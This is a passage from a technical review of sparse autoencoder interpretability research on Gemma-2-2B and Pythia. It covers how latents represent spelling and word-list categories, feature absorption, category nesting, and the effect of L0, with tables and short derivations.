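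The extra tokens tend to have the letter near the start. Each letter's region contains 25 to 90 percent of the tokens with that letter second but not first, compared with only 3 to 27 percent of the tokens with it in neither position. This description is still loose, since the region for b includes "getBean" and "listBox", where b comes fourth or fifth but begins the second word of a compound name. Zhang and colleagues tried four simple descriptions, from "starts with the letter" to "contains the letter", as well as rules written by a language model. On the whole vocabulary, all of them reached an F1 of only 0.55 to 0.65.

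Most of the tokens a region leaves out are not English. For example, the region for b misses Indonesian verbs that start with "ber". In the regions that are too wide, a linear classifier trained on the activation vectors typically identifies the right letter for 97 percent of the letter's tokens inside the region but only 36 percent of those outside it. Gemma represents the first letter of the tokens outside weakly, so the SAE is only partly responsible for missing them.

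### Categories inside categories

Every token that starts with "st" also starts with "s", so one human category lies inside the other. Zhang and colleagues took 1,614 such pairs and compared the two categories' regions in each SAE, for a total of 58,104 cases. A pair stays nested if the smaller category's region lies inside the larger one's but not the reverse. It merges if both categories have the same or nearly the same region. It is not nested if neither region lies inside the other.

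| Smaller category in larger one | Cases | Nested | Merged | Not nested | Larger category has no usable region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-letter prefix in letter ("st" in s) | 11,484 | 0.3% | 38.2% | 26.8% | 34.3% |
| Control: random part of the letter | 11,484 | 0.1% | 64.1% | 1.4% | 34.3% |
| Three-letter prefix in two-letter prefix ("str" in "st") | 39,636 | 0.9% | 39.4% | 32.3% | 27.0% |
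| Word list in group (weekdays in time) | 396 | 12.4% | 20.7% | 59.8% | 6.6% |
| Control: random part of the group | 396 | 0.8% | 79.0% | 13.4% | 6.6% |
| All pairs, without controls | 58,104 | 0.8% | 39.4% | 29.3% | 30.1% |

The order is reversed in the few remaining cases. Pairs whose larger category has no usable region can't be nested, but excluding them raises the nested share to only about 1 percent.

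The controls are random subsets of the larger category, each with as many tokens as the smaller category. They mostly merge, because the smallest latent that fires on 70 percent of their tokens is usually the one for the whole letter. Merging therefore happens to any set of tokens without its own latent, and doesn't mean the SAE has confused two categories. However, 27 percent of prefixes end up outside the letter's region, which random subsets almost never do. This requires another latent that fires on most of the prefix and has a region smaller than the letter's but extending well beyond it.

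For example, in the Top-K SAE with about 4,000 latents and an L0 of 40, the lattice places the prefix "tw" under w instead of t. The region for t has 10,347 training tokens and the region for w has 5,138. Both regions include tokens with the letter in second place, so most "tw" tokens fall into both. The region for w is smaller, so it becomes the region for "tw", and only 6 percent of it lies inside the region for t. "Wa" also gets the region for w, but w is its first letter, so that pair merges.

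Across the SAEs, a prefix lies in its first letter's region 96 percent of the time and in its second letter's region 44 percent of the time. Many prefixes therefore lie in both regions, so the groups do not form a tree.

The 29 percent figure depends partly on the rule that each category gets a single region. In the same SAE, the region for a has 12,716 tokens, and the region of a latent for tokens that contain m has 12,147. "Am" gets the m region because that region is 4 percent smaller. If the m region had been slightly larger than the a region, "am" would have merged with a. When the larger category in a pair has a region, that region still contains the smaller category in 78 to 98 percent of cases, depending on the kind of pair.

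An exact rule, which accepts a latent only if it fires on every token of a category, would always preserve inclusion. But this would be almost useless, because in 96 percent of the pairs the larger category would have no region.

The word lists test meaning instead of spelling. Zhang and colleagues wrote 16 lists by hand, such as weekdays, months and countries, and placed several of them in four groups: time, number, place and person. Weekdays have their own latents, but these tend to lie outside the region for time. A list and its group are not nested in 60 percent of cases, compared with 13 percent for random subsets. Word lists stay properly nested more often than any other kind of category. Both figures come from only 11 list-group pairs, repeated in 36 SAEs, so a few unusual lists could change them a lot.

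The SAEs rarely place unrelated categories in the same region. Two different letters share a region in 0.3 percent of cases, and two different word lists do in 1.1 percent.

### Conjunctions and round trips

The prefix "tw" is also a conjunction of two conditions, that t comes first and that w comes second. Even without a latent for "tw", the dictionary could represent it through the joint region of two latents, one for each condition. This almost never works for prefixes. The joint region has a median F1 of 0.03, and it exceeds 0.7 in fewer than 0.1 percent of the 11,484 cases. Adding more latents raises that share to 1.3 percent, compared with 0.3 percent for the best single latent. Regions that only roughly mark "this letter near the start" are probably too imprecise to determine the order of two letters.

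Joint regions for a word list and its spelling, such as weekdays with a leading space, exceed 0.7 in 0.4 percent of cases, or 3.8 percent with more latents. The main exception is still leading spaces and capital letters, which combine better with each other. Zhang and colleagues also compared a conjunction's own region with the joint region of its two parts. These match in at most 4 percent of cases where both parts have a region, so combining regions in the lattice rarely matches combining the human categories.

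A round-trip test checks whether a human category can be recovered from its region. It starts with the category, finds its region, and then finds the smallest human category that contains at least 70 percent of that region. The test returns the original category for only 0.3 percent of all categories and 6 percent of letters. For another 37.5 percent of categories it returns a broader one, and it never returns a narrower one. For example, if the region for the letter b includes "getBean", the test might return "contains b".

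Trips that start from a latent succeed more often. A language model writes a rule for the latent, Zhang and colleagues look up the region for the tokens that match the rule, and 46 percent of the time this leads back to the same latent. The comparison favours these trips, because a language model can write a rule for any set of tokens, while an SAE has a limited set of latents. Still, the result fits the kind-of tests, in which most pairs passed when the broader latent was specific. Finding a human category in the SAE is much harder than describing one of the SAE's narrow groups, which people can often do.

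### Absorption as a child replacing its parent

Feature absorption is one reason a latent can miss part of a category. Chanin and colleagues found an example in their SAE for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, where the latent for words starting with S does not fire on "short". A latent for variants of "short" fires instead. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the direction a linear classifier uses for S, about a fifth of the S latent's similarity. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of the S direction.

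To find out whether Gemma uses that contribution, they prompted the model to name the word's first letter and set one latent at a time to zero. They measured how far the correct letter's score fell relative to the average score of the other letters. Removing the "short" latent had by far the largest effect. When they repeated the test after removing only the S component from that latent's direction, the effect nearly disappeared. The "short" latent was therefore telling the model that the word starts with S.

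Their explanation is the pressure for sparsity, which they prove favours every further step towards absorption. Let $p$ and $c$ be perpendicular directions of length 1 for a parent and a child, and let δ be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. The parent's latent has encoder row $p - \delta c$ and decoder direction $p$. The child's latent has encoder row $c$ and decoder direction $c + \delta p$. On an input with both features, $x = p + c$, their activations and the reconstruction are

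$$a_p = 1 - \delta, \qquad a_c = 1, \qquad \hat{x} = (1-\delta)\,p + (c + \delta p) = p + c.$$

The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, and δ has no effect on inputs with only the parent. On inputs that also contain the child, the total activation is $2 - \delta$, so the sparsity penalty falls until δ reaches 1, where the parent's latent does not activate. The penalty falls further than in the earlier "wolf" example because the proof allows the child's decoder direction to be longer than 1.

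Absorption can also be partial. In artificial data where the parent feature varied in strength, its latent fired at 0.22 instead of 1 when both features were at full strength, and it stopped firing when the parent's strength dropped to 0.75. Even when 5 percent of the child's occurrences were without the parent, the parent's latent fired at only 0.67 on inputs with both. A table of crosses would not show these weakened activations.

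Chanin and colleagues measured absorption in real SAEs by counting a token only if the linear classifier identified its first letter, all the main latents for that letter were inactive, and one other latent aligned with the letter had a much larger effect on the answer than the rest. This excludes partial absorption and cases where absorption is spread across several latents, so it probably underestimates the problem. They still found absorption in every SAE they tested, with higher rates in wider and sparser ones. The measure stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has copied the first letter to the position where it will answer.

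### Absorption as an overlap

Zhang and colleagues tested whether an absorbing latent's region lies inside the parent's, as one might expect if the latent represents a child. They used a similar measure, based on a latent's contribution to the letter's direction instead of its effect on the answer. None of the absorbing latents they found lie below the parent, and 99.99 percent are neither above nor below it. They conclude that absorption is an overlap between two model concepts rather than a child inside its parent.

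The position in the lattice can't settle this question. If the "short" latent fires only on "short" and the S latent is silent there, their regions share no tokens. Neither region is then below the other, even though "short" starts with S. Complete absorption of a true child always produces this pattern, as it did in Chanin and colleagues' artificial data.

The tokens that the absorbing latents fire on are better evidence for an overlap, because about half of them don't start with the letter. A true child of "starts with s" would fire only on words that start with s. Many absorbing latents instead represent a word or stem and its translations, such as "home", "hogar", "hjem" and "zuhause". Others represent letter sequences, like the "st" latent that absorbs tokens from the s latent.

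In both accounts, the s latent does not fire on a token such as "stasis", and the more specific "st" latent fires and supplies the s direction. The accounts differ over which other tokens the absorbing latent fires on. The "short" latent fits the parent–child account because variants of "short" all start with S. The "st" latent fits the overlap account because it also fires on "RestController", which does not start with S.

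The pressure for sparsity may produce both kinds. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained SAEs on artificial data in which one feature tended to occur with four others, without any strict hierarchy. When the L0 was 1.8 instead of the correct 2, the latents for those four features each took on part of the first feature's direction. The "st" latent could have acquired its s component this way, since "st" and an initial s often occur together. Nobody has tested this on Gemma.

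Zhang and colleagues also examined why the parent can fail to fire when a child does. In a Top-K SAE with $k = 20$, the parent's score is positive on 85 to 96 percent of the tokens where only a child fires, compared with 2 to 12 percent for a random latent. The parent would therefore usually fire on these tokens if the number of active latents weren't limited. But when $k$ is 80 or more, its median rank is between 500 and 2,900, so letting a few more latents fire in a trained SAE usually wouldn't make the parent fire. In ReLU SAEs, a parent that doesn't fire has a score of zero or less by definition, but its score is still among the highest 3 percent.

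Absorption is spread over many latents. In the Top-K SAE with about 65,000 latents and an L0 of 40, a letter has about 79 absorbing latents, and it takes 26 of them to account for half of the absorbed tokens. Adding all 79 to the letter's family would recover the absorbed tokens but would also bring in many words that start with other letters.

However, absorption accounts for only 19 percent of the tokens that a letter's region misses across all the SAEs. Some very sparse ReLU SAEs have no good latent for the letter, and the Indonesian verbs are mostly missed because Gemma represents their first letter weakly. Of 84 "ber" verbs that the classifier got right but the parent missed, other latents absorbed only one. A missing cross between a parent and its child therefore isn't enough to diagnose absorption, because some other latent also has to carry the parent's direction.

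### How much depends on L0

The test of parent-based families showed that the relation between a letter's main latent and its children (other latents with at least half of their training tokens in the letter) changes sharply with L0. These figures are for three Top-K SAEs with about 65,000 latents, averaged over the letters.

| | L0 of 40 | L0 of 160 | L0 of 640 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the main latent fires when a child does | 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
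| Share of the letter's tokens on which only a child fires | 35% | 4% | 0% |
| Letters for which the main latent fires on at least half of the tokens | 0.3 | 1.0 | 8.9 |
| Precision of the main latent | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| Letters whose region contains no other whole letter | 23% | 96% | 27% |

The 0.99 in the last column is weak evidence of a hierarchy, because a latent that covers about nine letters fires alongside many others by chance. The main latent in the middle column isn't specific to its letter either, since most of the tokens that activate it start with a different one.

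Zhang and colleagues describe the three columns as stages of one relation, which moves from absorption through nesting to mixed meaning. This description helps in reading the table, but the columns come from separately trained SAEs, so no individual pair of latents passes through the stages. L0 also isn't the only influence on the chance that the main latent fires with a child. At the same L0 of 40, that chance is 0.65 in the SAE with about 4,000 latents. It is also 0.65 in a ReLU SAE with 65,000 latents and an L0 of 187.

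Chanin and colleagues found a similar trade-off in SAEs from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection. Latents at low L0 were precise but missed many instances of their letter, while those at high L0 missed fewer but were less precise. An L0 of about 25 to 50 gave the best balance in the first half of the model, and 50 to 100 in the second. For rare letters such as z, the lowest L0 they tested was best. They also tried to change the letter that Gemma named by turning off one letter's latent and turning on another's. This worked best at an L0 of 75 to 150, so the right setting also depends on what the latents are for.

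Chanin and Garriga-Alonso make the stronger claim that an SAE has a correct L0, which is the number of features present on an average input. They tested this with 50 artificial features of varying frequencies and correlations, of which 11 were present on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered all 50. With an L0 of 18, it still learned many of them correctly, but with an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features. At that L0, the mixtures reconstructed the data better than the true features, with an error of 2.73 compared with 4.88. Choosing an SAE by its reconstruction error can therefore favour the wrong dictionary.

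Nobody knows the correct L0 (the average number of latents active per input) for a real model, so one proposal is to estimate it by comparing the SAE's decoder directions. Mixing the same features into many latents makes their directions more alike, and in artificial data the average absolute cosine similarity between directions was lowest at the correct L0. For Gemma-2-2B, the L0 chosen this way also gave the best results when only a few latents were used to identify a concept. By this standard, most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0. Families found in such SAEs are therefore doubtful because of both absorption and mixing.

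### Categories beyond spelling

The Gemma results cover one layer of one model and use isolated tokens instead of normal sentences. Almost all the categories are based on spelling, and the word lists also identify words without context. Zhang and colleagues set the thresholds by hand and checked only some of the alternatives. They also added the tests behind "the letter near the start" after seeing their first results, so that description needs confirmation on other data.

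In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) looked for categories of meaning from WordNet, such as fruit (apple, banana and pear), in SAEs for the small language model Pythia-160m. They use "absorption" to mean that one parent latent replaces its children, which saves latents but loses what distinguishes an apple from a pear. Chanin and colleagues use the word for almost the reverse.

Suppose $k$ children are active at once, and each differs from the shared direction by an amount α. Separate latents for the children reconstruct the input perfectly at a cost of $\lambda k$, where λ is the charge per active latent. A single parent latent costs λ plus an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The parent is cheaper when λ is above

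$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

With three active children and $\alpha^2 = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.75. With one active child, using the parent is never better, because replacing one latent with another doesn't reduce the number of active latents. This limits the theory, since narrow features under the same parent rarely fire together in practice.

*HiPACE* tested the theory on real SAEs by measuring how much better the decoder directions match a family's shared direction than its children's directions. The theory predicts a larger difference in families with a lower threshold. *HiPACE* chose its measures using 50 families, then tested them on new ones. The correlation between the threshold and the difference, controlling for family size, was −0.61 for 75 families at layer 6 and −0.91 for 41 families at layer 11. Families with randomly swapped children did not reproduce these correlations,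 so the dictionaries reflect something about real categories. But the random families weren't matched on word frequency and spelling at the same time, so *HiPACE* can't fully separate meaning from their effects.

Adding a family's parent direction to the activations at layer 6 made Pythia more likely to predict the word for the category, and subtracting it made that word less likely. Adding a child's direction instead produced the same median shift in the output. Members of the fruit category thus share a set of directions in Pythia, but the experiment doesn't identify a separate latent for fruit above those for apple and pear.
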